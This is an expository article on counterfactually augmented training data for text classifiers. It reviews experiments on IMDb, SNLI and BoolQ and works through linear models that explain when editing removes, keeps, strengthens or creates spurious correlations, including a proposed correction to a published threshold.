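# When counterfactual training data adds spurious correlations instead of removing them

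## What counterfactual training data is and how it is meant to work

Counterfactual training data consists of labelled examples that people or programs make by editing existing examples just enough to change the correct label. For example, changing a few words can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. A classifier (a program that assigns labels to texts) then trains on both versions. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data, or CAD. Classifiers often reach the right answer by relying on features of a text that are irrelevant to the question, and CAD is meant to correct this. It works in some settings, but in others it has no effect or makes the problem worse, largely because of how people edit the examples.

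Suppose that in a collection of film reviews, most reviews of romances are favourable and most reviews of horror films are not. A classifier can then score well by treating "romantic" as praise and "horror" as blame. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" are closer to what Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same across datasets. Testing on held-out reviews from the same collection cannot distinguish the two kinds of feature, because genre predicts the label there too. An out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source, is more likely to distinguish them. For example, restaurant reviews often contain "awful" but rarely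 contain "horror".

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) prefer a causal definition in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They consider a feature spuriously related to a label if changing either one would not change the other, and the two are correlated only because of something else, such as a common cause. The two definitions usually agree about genre, but not always. A link between genre and sentiment in book reviews would probably not hold in reviews of kitchen appliances, but it might hold in reviews of audiobooks. A classifier that uses a causally irrelevant feature can therefore pass an out-of-distribution test if the new source resembles the old one.

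### The editing protocol

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton recruited editors through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In total, 518 workers contributed edits to the final datasets. The first task used IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers dropped the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. They asked two workers to revise each review so that the opposite label fit, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They inspected the revisions by hand, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each review. This gave 2,440 pairs, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

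The second task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. The seed examples, the originals from which editors make counterfactuals, came from SNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. Workers rewrote the hypothesis with the premise fixed, once for each of the two other labels. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise in the same way with the hypothesis fixed, so each seed example has four edited versions. For example, given a premise about an older man with glasses, one worker changed "The man has no glasses" (a contradiction) to "The man wears glasses" (an entailment). Three other workers then checked each label. The researchers discarded about 9% of the data, which left 6,664 edited pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

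When two workers edited the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25% (the number of positions both changed, divided by the number either changed). For the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, and any one edit uses only some of them.

### Why a pair should cancel a correlation

The reasoning behind the method is mostly arithmetic. If 80 of 100 romance reviews are positive, adding an edited copy of each review with the opposite label and the same genre gives 100 positive and 100 negative reviews.

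| Reviews of romances | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 | 20 |
| Edited twins | 20 | 80 |
| Together | 100 | 100 |

Before editing, a classifier that used only the genre could be right 80% of the time by always predicting "positive", but once the twins are added, the same prediction is right only half the time. This holds whatever the starting numbers, because if *p* of *n* reviews are positive, their twins add *n* − *p* positive reviews and *p* negative ones, for a total of *n* of each. Nobody has to know beforehand that genre is the problem, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

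The calculation depends on the edit changing only what determines the label. If workers who turned praise into criticism had also tended to turn romances into thrillers, the second row of the table would be wrong and genre could still predict sentiment.

### What training on the pairs changed

For genre words, the assumption seems to have held. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, on the original reviews alone and then on the edited reviews alone. In both cases, "horror", "romantic" and many stranger words ("jesus", "script", "minutes") were among the strongest predictors of sentiment. When the SVM was trained on both sets together, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

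The percentages below are the accuracies of the SVM and of BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned for a single task.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7k originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1.7k edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3.4k) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
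| 3.4k originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

An SVM trained on originals does no better than chance on the edited reviews, and doubling the number of originals hardly helps. BERT trained on originals loses much less accuracy on the edited reviews. The last two rows also show that the method lowers accuracy on the original test by a point or two compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data.

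However, the same pool of workers edited both the training and test reviews, so success on the edited test reviews is weak evidence of robustness. The out-of-distribution tests provide stronger evidence. On Yelp reviews, BERT scored 89.4% after training on the pairs and 85.3% after training on the same number of original reviews. On Amazon product reviews, it scored 85.1% and 80.0%, respectively. Across five kinds of classifier and three outside sources, training on the pairs gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

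The clearest NLI result is that training on edited pairs made it harder to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could exploit this shortcut to reach 69.0% accuracy when trained on the full SNLI data, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. Trained on 8,300 original pairs, it reached 60.2%, but on a same-sized mixture of original and edited pairs it reached only 44.0%. Accuracy fell because three of the five versions of each seed example share one hypothesis but have three different labels. A BERT classifier that saw both sentences improved on edited premises, from 44.6% with 8,300 originals to 64.6% with the mixture, but lost about four points on ordinary SNLI. All these tests used SNLI and its edited versions, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to data from another source.

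### An account of why it works

In a second paper Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a small mathematical model. A hidden common cause *z* influences two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and only *x*₁ influences the label *y*:

*x*₁ = *bz* + noise, *x*₂ = *cz* + noise, *y* = *ax*₁ + noise.

With enough data, ordinary least-squares regression gives *x*₁ the weight *a* and *x*₂ the weight 0, as it should. But if *x*₁ is measured with error, the regression also gives *x*₂ some weight, because *x*₂ shares a cause with *x*₁ and so provides information about *x*₁ that the measurement lacks. If *a*, *b*, *c* and all the other variances are 1, and the measurement error has variance *s*, the weights are 3/(3 + 2*s*) on *x*₁ and *s*/(3 + 2*s*) on *x*₂. They are 1 and 0 when *s* = 0, 0.6 and 0.2 when *s* = 1, and approach 0 and 0.5 as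 *s* goes to infinity.

The words of a review are observed without error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect internal representation of them, learned from limited data, has an effect similar to measurement error. Editing then resembles an intervention on *x*₁. If someone sets *x*₁ without regard to *z*, *x*₂ no longer carries any information about *y*, and its weight is zero however noisy the measurement. They also work through the reverse case, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words and the editor supplies the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. They acknowledge that extending the argument from Gaussian variables to prose is speculative.

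The model does yield a prediction. If the spans that editors change are like *x*₁, then replacing them with random words should damage a classifier badly, above all on outside data. Random words in the spans that editors leave alone should do less harm out of domain, and might even help. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on 1.7k original IMDb reviews with varying amounts of such noise, with these accuracies:

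| Words replaced in the training reviews | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| All edited spans | 76.7 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| 30% of the unedited text | 86.9 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| All of the unedited text | 78.0 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM starts from a higher IMDb figure than in the earlier paper, so only the changes within this table are comparable. The SVM results match the prediction. BERT's also match while the noise is light, but it loses more than 13 points on Yelp once all the unedited text is replaced with noise, though that is still far less than it loses when the edited spans are replaced. The pattern did not appear when the researchers chose the spans using attention weights or saliency scores, two automatic ways of finding influential words, instead of having people choose them. Automatic rewriting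 also did poorly. BERT trained on originals together with the output of four systems for reversing a review's sentiment scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 83.3% with human edits and 80.0% with originals alone.

The noise test is decent evidence that people find the right places to edit. Its classifiers were trained only on original reviews, so it does not show how training on the edits affects a classifier. It also does not show that an editor changes every span that bears on the label. The model does not address this problem because it has only one relevant feature, while a review has many.

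### Later tests, and three ways to fail

Later results depend a good deal on the task. In *CREST* (2023), the human edits of IMDb reviews improved a sentiment classifier called SPECTRA on every outside dataset. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that freer machine rewrites beat the human edits on most outside data, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from keeping edits minimal. For sexism and hate speech, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in *People Make Better Edits* (2023). Human-made counterfactuals lowered its accuracy on the home dataset and raised it on nearly all the others. Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, showed similar trends at somewhat lower scores.

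Results have been worse for NLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding the edited pairs to the seed examples helped on outside data, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs could also make a classifier less robust on challenge examples, which researchers choose so that a known spurious correlation gives the wrong answer. A method for removing such correlations should not have this effect, and it might go wrong in at least three ways.

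Counterfactual editing may strengthen an existing correlation. In SNLI, most hypotheses that contain "no" or "not" are already contradictions. An editor asked to write a contradiction will naturally think of adding a negation, and each one added strengthens the correlation. There is a hint of this in the word counts that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published. "No" is among the ten words that workers most often inserted when revising a hypothesis into a contradiction, and it isn't in the top ten for any other kind of revision.

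Editing can also create a new correlation if it leaves a trace, meaning a feature that it changes even though the feature does not determine the label. For example, some workers made reviews negative by putting sarcastic quotation marks around the praise. If enough of them had done so, quotation marks would have begun to predict a negative review. Edits certainly left some traces, since BERT correctly classified film reviews as edited or original 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kaushik and colleagues ran that check because they worried that a classifier might treat the two sorts of text differently. This result alone does not show a spurious correlation, because half of the edited reviews are positive and half negative, and a trace does harm only if it appears more often with one label than the other.

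The remaining failure is that a model can stop using a robust feature because nobody edited it. The arithmetic of the genre table applies to whatever editors leave unchanged, whether or not it is spurious. For example, one worker reversed a review that praised a film's "deep" and "realistic" view by keeping both adjectives and adding a sneering remark. If every editor did this, "realistic" would appear equally often in good and bad reviews, and a classifier would learn to ignore a word that is usually informative.

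Of these, Joshi and He mainly document the growth of old correlations and the neglect of unedited robust features. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found a problem that does not fit the scheme neatly. Their classifiers for sexism and hate speech relied too heavily on words for gender and identity, which do matter to the label, regardless of the context that determines whether a post containing them is hostile.

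## How an edit changes the correlation between a feature and the label

The genre table above covers the simplest case, in which editors don't change a feature. In practice they change many features, some by accident, and the result depends on the direction and size of each change. Joshi and He analyze this for a linear classifier with normally distributed features. Their model shows when editing removes a spurious correlation, and a short extension shows when editing leaves the correlation unchanged, strengthens it or creates a new one.

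### What a classifier learns from the original examples

In the model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has some robust features, *x*ᵣ, and some spurious features, *x*ₛ, all of them numbers. For a given label, the features vary independently of one another around means that depend on the label:

*x*ᵣ = *yμ*ᵣ + noise, *x*ₛ = *yμ*ₛ + noise.

A feature with *μ* = 1 therefore averages 1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones. The robust features have the same *μ* in every dataset, whereas *μ*ₛ may shrink, become zero or change sign in new data. In this model the label generates the features, whereas in the model by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues a feature generated the label. Joshi and He chose this direction because they think it matches how most data for tasks such as NLI is created, for example when a writer starts from a label and writes a sentence to fit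 it.

The classifier predicts *y* with a weighted sum of the features, and least squares picks the weights from an unlimited supply of examples. The weights *w* solve

Cov(*x*, *x*) *w* = Cov(*x*, *y*).

The right-hand side is easy to find. The label and the features all average zero, so a feature's covariance with the label is the average of *xy*, which is *y*²*μ* = *μ*. If the noise has variance 1, the matrix on the left is the identity matrix plus *μμ*ᵀ, and the solution is

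*w* = *μ* / (1 + ‖*μ*‖²),

where *μ* lists the means of all the features, robust and spurious, and ‖*μ*‖² is the sum of their squares. Each feature gets a weight proportional to its covariance with the label, and nothing in the data marks out the features that will still work elsewhere.

Suppose there is one feature of each kind, with *μ*ᵣ = 1 and *μ*ₛ = 0.5. The weights are then 1/2.25 = 0.44 and 0.5/2.25 = 0.22. A classifier that predicts from the sign of the weighted sum is right 86.8% of the time on data like its training data, but only 74.9% of the time when *μ*ₛ is −0.5. A classifier that ignored *x*ₛ would be right 84.1% of the time on both. Counterfactual data should lead the classifier to this robust solution, which has weights *μ*ᵣ/(1 + ‖*μ*ᵣ‖²) on *x*ᵣ and zero on *x*ₛ.

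### The ideal edit

Joshi and He represent an edit as adding a vector *z* to an example and flipping its label, so the seed example (*x*, *y*) yields the counterfactual (*x* + *z*, −*y*). The direction of *z* must depend on the label, because editors make favourable reviews worse and unfavourable ones better. The edit therefore moves the robust features by *yz*ᵣ and the spurious features by *yz*ₛ.

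Ideally, *z*ₛ = 0 and *z*ᵣ = −2*μ*ᵣ. The edit then leaves the spurious features unchanged and shifts the average of the robust features for positive examples from *μ*ᵣ to −*μ*ᵣ, the average for negative examples. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of seeds and counterfactuals. The covariance of *x*ₛ with the label is *μ*ₛ among the seeds and −*μ*ₛ among the counterfactuals, so it cancels overall, as the genre counts did. The covariance between *x*ᵣ and *x*ₛ also cancels, because the edit reverses *x*ᵣ and leaves *x*ₛ alone. This matters because least squares can give weight to a feature that has no covariance with the label if that feature helps to correct another. With both covariances at zero, the weight on *x*ₛ is zero. The covariance of *x*ᵣ with the label is still *μ*ᵣ, so the classifier arrives at the robust solution.

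Joshi and He make a small slip in defining this edit as the one that maximises the probability of the new label given the edited features. No finite edit does so, because pushing a review further always makes its label more certain. An edit of −2*μ*ᵣ instead maximises the probability density of the edited features given the new label. This is arguably the better goal, since editors should turn a good review into a typical bad one rather than the most damning one possible.

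### Edits that move other features

Now take any feature *a*, robust or spurious, and suppose that editing moves it by *yz*ₐ. In a counterfactual the feature averages *y*(*μ*ₐ + *z*ₐ) and the label is −*y*, so its covariance with the label among counterfactuals is −(*μ*ₐ + *z*ₐ). With equal numbers of seeds and counterfactuals, the covariance in the whole training set is the average of the two:

½[*μ*ₐ − (*μ*ₐ + *z*ₐ)] = −*z*ₐ/2.

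The formula no longer contains the original *μ*ₐ, so the new correlation depends only on how editors moved the feature, not on how strong the correlation was before. The formula and the numerical examples below are an unpublished extension of Joshi and He's model, but the formula requires only their definitions.

We can compare the new covariance with the old one by writing *z*ₐ as −2*kμ*ₐ, which makes the new covariance *kμ*ₐ. If *k* is 0, editors leave the feature alone and its correlation with the label disappears. If *k* is between 0 and 1, they move the feature part of the way towards what is typical of the new label, and the correlation weakens but survives. If *k* is 1, they move it all the way and the correlation is as strong as before. If *k* is greater than 1, they move it too far and strengthen the correlation. If *k* is negative, they move it in the opposite direction and reverse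 the correlation.

The next table continues the earlier example (*μ*ᵣ = 1, *μ*ₛ = 0.5). Editors make the ideal change to the robust feature but also shift the spurious one. The last two columns give accuracy on unedited examples, first where the spurious correlation is the same as in the seeds and then where it is reversed.

| *k* | Covariance of *x*ₛ with label | Weight on *x*ᵣ | Weight on *x*ₛ | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
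|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 86.8 | 74.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 86.5 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 86.3 | 68.0 |

At *k* = 1, the classifier's weights are exactly what they would be without counterfactuals. Above 1, it does worse on reversed data than it would have without augmentation. The weight on *x*ₛ grows more slowly than the covariance because large edits also make the feature more variable. From *k* = 0.5 to *k* = 2, accuracy on familiar data changes by less than a point while accuracy on reversed data falls by more than 12 points, so a held-out test from the original source would show almost none of the decline.

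The same calculation works for a word that is simply present or absent, with frequencies in place of means. Suppose that a small NLI dataset has 100 entailments and 100 contradictions, and that "not" appears in 2 of the entailed hypotheses and 10 of the contradictory ones. Editors turn each entailment into a contradiction and insert "not" in 30 hypotheses that lacked it. They also turn each contradiction into an entailment, deleting "not" from 8 of the 10 that had it. (These numbers are invented.)

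| Hypotheses containing "not" | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Counterfactuals | 2 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Together | 4 of 200 | 42 of 200 |

The gap between the two labels grows from 8 percentage points to 19, so *k* is about 2.4. Guessing "contradiction" whenever "not" appears would be right for 83% of the seeds that contain the word and 91% of the examples that contain it in the combined data. If the editors had left every "not" in place and changed only other words, each label would have had 12 examples with "not" in the combined data, and the word would not have helped predict the label.

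The combined gap is the average of the gap among the seeds (8 points) and the gap among the counterfactuals (30 points). Editing therefore strengthens a correlation exactly when it is stronger among the counterfactuals than among the seeds, in the same direction. The problem is how often editors insert "not", even though each insertion may be a good way to contradict a premise.

A feature with *μ*ₐ = 0 is uncorrelated with the label before editing, but if *z*ₐ is not zero, editing creates a correlation of −*z*ₐ/2. The sarcastic quotation marks mentioned earlier could be such a feature. Suppose they are equally common in positive and negative reviews at first, and that editors add them to 20% of the reviews they make negative and to none of those they make positive. Half of the negative reviews in the combined data are edited, so the share of reviews with quotation marks will be 10 percentage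 points higher among negative reviews than among positive ones.

Here the editors add the feature in one direction only, whereas in the model the two directions change it by equal and opposite amounts. The covariance depends only on the difference between the two changes. If editing raises the feature by *d*₊ when the seed is positive and by *d*₋ when it is negative, the final covariance is (*d*₋ − *d*₊)/4, which equals −*z*ₐ/2 when the changes are equal and opposite. If editing adds ten words to every review in both directions, length therefore has zero covariance with sentiment, even if the extra words make the edited reviews easy to spot.

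### Unequal numbers of seeds and counterfactuals

If counterfactuals make up a share *p* of the training data, the covariance is a weighted average:

(1 − *p*)*μ*ₐ − *p*(*μ*ₐ + *z*ₐ) = (1 − 2*p*)*μ*ₐ − *pz*ₐ.

If the editors leave a feature unchanged, its correlation with the label becomes (1 − 2*p*)*μ*ₐ, where *μ*ₐ is the original correlation and *p* is the fraction of the training data that is counterfactual. One counterfactual for every three seeds (*p* = 1/4) removes half of the correlation, and one for every seed (*p* = 1/2) removes it all. Even with perfect editors, adding more than that reverses the correlation. With two for every seed (*p* = 2/3), it becomes −*μ*ₐ/3, so a spurious feature that used to suggest a positive label now suggests a negative one.

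For a feature that editors move, the covariance is *μ*ₐ multiplied by 1 − 2*p*(1 − *k*). At *k* = 1, the share of counterfactuals, *p*, does not affect the covariance. At *k* = 2, the multiplier is 1 + 2*p*, so adding counterfactuals strengthens the correlation, and using fewer of them limits the increase.

The share of edited examples needed to remove the correlation depends on the number of labels. If *K* labels are equally common and editors choose each new label evenly from the others, a feature that the edits leave unchanged keeps a fraction 1 − *pK*/(*K* − 1) of its correlation with the label, where *p* is the share of edited examples. NLI has three labels, so one counterfactual per seed leaves a quarter of the correlation. Removing all of it takes two counterfactuals per seed, one for each of the other labels, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected for each sentence their workers revised.

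### Edits that miss some of the robust features

The formula −*z*ₐ/2 also applies to robust features that nobody edits. For these, *z*ₐ = 0, so their covariance with the label falls to zero, as it does for the spurious features. Joshi and He call this an incomplete edit. They split the robust features into *x*ᵣ₁, which editors change by the ideal amount, and *x*ᵣ₂, which editors do not change. Least squares then gives *x*ᵣ₁ the weight *μ*ᵣ₁/(1 + *a*), where *a* = ‖*μ*ᵣ₁‖², and gives zero weight to both *x*ᵣ₂ and *x*ₛ, since the data no longer contain anything to distinguish them.

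Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor takes the hypothesis that the two children are eating something and changes "eating" to "drinking" to make it a contradiction. A classifier that adds up evidence from single words will learn from this pair to use only the verb. It will then have no basis for rejecting the hypothesis that *three* children are eating, although a classifier trained on ordinary examples might have learned to use the number. In the extreme case, editors reverse every entailment by inserting a negation, and the classifier relies on negation alone.

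Incomplete editing therefore has a benefit, the loss of *x*ₛ, and a cost, the loss of *x*ᵣ₂. Proposition 1 in Joshi and He's paper compares the two. They measure a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the robust solution, and they set the noise variance, ‖*μ*ᵣ‖² and ‖*μ*ₛ‖² all to 1. With this scaling, *a* is the share of the robust signal that editors cover. The unaugmented classifier has an error of 1/6. According to the proposition, training on incompletely edited data gives a larger error than that if

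*a* < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.768.

On this account, editors would have to cover more than three quarters of the robust signal before augmentation was worth doing.

### A recalculation of the threshold

The threshold appears to be too high because the proof omits a term. The robust solution outputs *μ*ᵣᵀ*x*ᵣ/2, and the incompletely augmented classifier outputs *μ*ᵣ₁ᵀ*x*ᵣ₁/(1 + *a*). The average squared difference between these outputs has three terms. The first, the average of (*μ*ᵣᵀ*x*ᵣ)²/4, is 1/2. The second, the average of (*μ*ᵣ₁ᵀ*x*ᵣ₁)²/(1 + *a*)², is *a*/(1 + *a*). The third is the cross term, which is minus the average of (*μ*ᵣᵀ*x*ᵣ)(*μ*ᵣ₁ᵀ*x*ᵣ₁)/(1 + *a*).

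In the cross term, Joshi and He set the covariance between the edited and the unedited robust features to zero, which makes the term equal to *a*. But these features are independent only for a given label. Across the whole dataset both depend on *y*, and their covariance is *μ*ᵣ₂*μ*ᵣ₁ᵀ. (The first term of the same expansion does include this covariance, so the proof is not consistent about it.) With the covariance restored, the cross term is

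[*a*(1 + *a*) + *a*(1 − *a*)]/(1 + *a*) = 2*a*/(1 + *a*),

and the error becomes

1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − 2*a*/(1 + *a*) = (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)).

This is greater than 1/6 only when *a* < 1/2.

Comparing the classifiers' accuracy on data where *x*ₛ has become uninformative gives the same threshold. The unaugmented classifier is right 76.0% of the time. Accuracy after incomplete editing rises with *a* and passes 76.0% at exactly *a* = 1/2.

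| Share of robust signal edited (*a*) | Error, published formula | Error, recalculated | Accuracy where *x*ₛ is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 67.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.386 | 0.214 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 78.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.056 | 81.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1 |
| No augmentation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0 |

The two accounts disagree when *a* is between 0.5 and 0.768. At *a* = 0.6, for example, the augmented classifier does much worse than the unaugmented one according to the published formula, but it actually does better on both measures.

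No published correction has turned up, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists no erratum for Joshi and He's 2022 conference paper. In another version of the text, the proposition is that augmentation does worse if ‖*μ*ᵣ₂‖ > ‖*μ*ₛ‖, meaning that the neglected robust features are more informative than the spurious ones. The recalculation supports this version, though its condition is stricter than necessary. If the spurious features have strength *b* = ‖*μ*ₛ‖² instead of 1, the exact threshold is *a* < 1/(1 + *b*).

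The qualitative point therefore still holds. When the spurious correlation is weak, augmentation has little to remove and can easily lose more by discarding robust signal than it gains. To break even, editors must cover 80% of the robust signal when *b* = 0.25, but only 20% when *b* = 4. These figures compare classifiers on data where the spurious correlation is either unchanged or absent, and the squared error is the same in both cases. The case for editing is stronger if the correlation reverses at full strength. With *b* = 1, the threshold for the squared error then drops from 1/2 to 1/8, and the unaugmented classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

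The model also gives a reason to expect varied edits to help. In an incomplete edit, every editor leaves the same features unchanged. Suppose instead that there are two equally informative robust features and each editor changes one of them at random. On average, each feature then moves half of the ideal distance, so *k* = 1/2 and both keep half of their covariance with the label. With ‖*μ*ᵣ‖² and *b* again equal to 1, the classifier gives the two features equal weights. Its accuracy where *x*ₛ is uninformative is 83.4%, close to the 84.1% of the robust solution and well above the 76.0% that results when every editor changes the same feature. Each editor changes only one feature in both cases, so the whole gain comes from variety. The classifier also gives *x*ₛ a small negative weight, which lowers its accuracy to 76.7% where the original correlation still holds. Joshi and He's experiments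 on types of edit test a version of this idea on real text.

### A model with words in place of numbers

A different analysis, published in 2021, treats a text as a list of words that are present or absent and asks when small edits leave a word equally common with both labels. It starts with a bias in the original data. Among the texts that contain word *i* and have the label 0, a fraction *r*ᵢ never make it into the dataset. The remaining texts that contain the word then have the label 1 with probability 1/(2 − *r*ᵢ), which is 2/3 when *r*ᵢ = 0.5. An editor changes a text and somebody assigns a label to the result, which may or may not differ from the old label. Two quantities describe the editing:

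- *e*ᵢ is the probability that the edit introduced word *i*, given that the edited text contains it.
- *s*ᵢ is the probability that the label changed, given that the edited text contains word *i*. The researchers call this the edit sensitivity.

They show that the word is unbiased among the edited texts, with *p*(*y*′ | *x*ᵢ′) = 1/2, if and only if

*r*ᵢ = 0 or *s*ᵢ = 1/2 or *e*ᵢ = 1.

In words, either there was no bias to begin with, or the label changes in exactly half of the edited texts that contain the word, or every occurrence of the word in the edited texts is new. The researchers dismiss the last option as impractical because editors would have to add each word to texts that lack it and never keep one that was already there. That leaves changing the label about half of the time. The conference version of the paper had a different condition, (1 + *e*ᵢ)/*s* = 2, which the researchers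 replaced after a reader found an error in the proof. The two conditions nearly agree when edits rarely introduce the word.

The researchers' formula for *p*(*y*′ | *x*ᵢ′) can be rearranged to show how much bias remains. The word's deviation from 1/2 after editing is its deviation before editing multiplied by

(1 − *e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*s*ᵢ).

The second factor has the same form as the 1 − 2*p* that the linear model gives for an untouched feature, because in both cases the correlation falls as the share of examples with flipped labels grows. But the word model covers only the edited texts, whereas the linear model also includes the seeds. If every edit flips the label, as in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's protocol, *s*ᵢ = 1 and the edited texts have the old bias in reverse, somewhat diluted by new words. Adding the seeds brings the share of flipped labels down to one half.

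The researchers compared two existing sets of edited texts. For BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity across words was 0.43 (the mean was 0.35). Many words in the original questions were correlated with one answer, but in the edited questions almost none were correlated more strongly than chance would explain. For IMDb reviews, where the sensitivity was 1.00, the overall pattern of bias was much the same before and after editing. This roughly matches the formula, because a bias that reverses direction stays the same size. The researchers tested for chance deviations with a *z*-statistic for each word, which can also be used to check finished datasets.

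Success means different things in the two models. In the word model, any link between a single word and the label is an artefact, even for a word like "amazing", because negation or sarcasm can always reverse its meaning. Editing therefore succeeds if it makes "amazing" equally common in good and bad reviews. In Joshi and He's model, the same result means losing a robust feature. The first standard makes sense as a long-term goal, because a classifier that understood context perfectly would not need the single-word link. But classifiers that do depend on such words lose accuracy when the link is removed.

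The word model also barely captures the main danger in the linear model. It assumes that editors choose which words to change independently of whether the label changes, and its formula ignores the edited text's label. It therefore cannot represent editors adding "not" mainly when they write new contradictions. Under these assumptions an unbiased word stays unbiased, whereas in the linear model a label-dependent edit gives it a covariance of −*z*ₐ/2. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic for human editing and that an edit procedure that violates them can introduce bias into unbiased data. They offer their result as a guideline for monitoring edits rather than a guarantee.

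### What both models leave out

The most serious omission in these models is probably context. In the linear model each feature adds a fixed amount of evidence, and the word model considers one word at a time, but meaning depends on how words combine. In the pizza example, "two" still matches the premise after the verb has changed, but the hypothesis is false because entailment requires every part of it to hold. An additive classifier can only treat the matching number as evidence that turned out to be wrong. A classifier able to represent the rule "every part must match" could learn from the edited verb without learning to ignore the number. A neural network might therefore neglect unedited features less than the linear model does, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

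Both models also treat the training set as separate examples. But counterfactuals come in pairs, and the formulas don't cover training methods that could use this pairing to learn directly from the difference between the two texts.

The last difference between the linear classifier and BERT is prior knowledge. The linear classifier has none, and it has unlimited data, so its weights depend only on the training set's covariances. BERT was pretrained on general text, so it might still use the word "realistic" sensibly even if nothing in the edited reviews supports that use. It might also learn to use an inserted "not" more quickly than the covariance alone would suggest, if negation is already prominent in its representation of a sentence. The formulas give the direction in which a set of edits pushes a classifier, but experiments are needed to measure how far a pretrained model moves.

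## What happens when editors change only a few kinds of feature

The linear model predicts that a classifier will neglect robust features that editors don't change. In the pizza example, editing only the verb would teach the classifier to ignore the number of children. Joshi and He looked for this effect in RoBERTa by training it on one type of edit and testing it on others. They found the effect, but it was consistent for only one type of edit and nearly disappeared when they added more ordinary examples.

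### Six types of edit

Joshi and He used grammatical rules to classify both the SNLI edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected and a set of edited questions from BoolQ. The table gives the amount of training data for each type of edit, counting both the edits and their seeds.

| Edit type | What the editor does | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a word such as "not" | 200 | 683 |
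| Quantifier | Changes a number word ("many" to "three") | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | Swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech ("swimming" to "running") | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | Only adds words ("the *tall* man") | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | Only removes words | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase and keeps the rest of the sentence's structure ("saw" to "had just met") | 2,760 | 1,866 |

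The SNLI editors clearly favored some kinds of edit. Resemantic edits make up 40% of the SNLI total, while negation and quantifier edits together make up 8%. If every edit comes with its own seed, the six types cover only about half of the 6,664 training edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected, so many edits presumably fit none of the types. The types also overlap, since changing "swimming" to "running" replaces both a word and a short phrase.

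### Training on one type at a time

For SNLI, only lexical, insertion and resemantic edits were numerous enough to train on. For each of these types, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 seeds and their 700 counterfactuals. The baseline was RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and averaged the accuracies:

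| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

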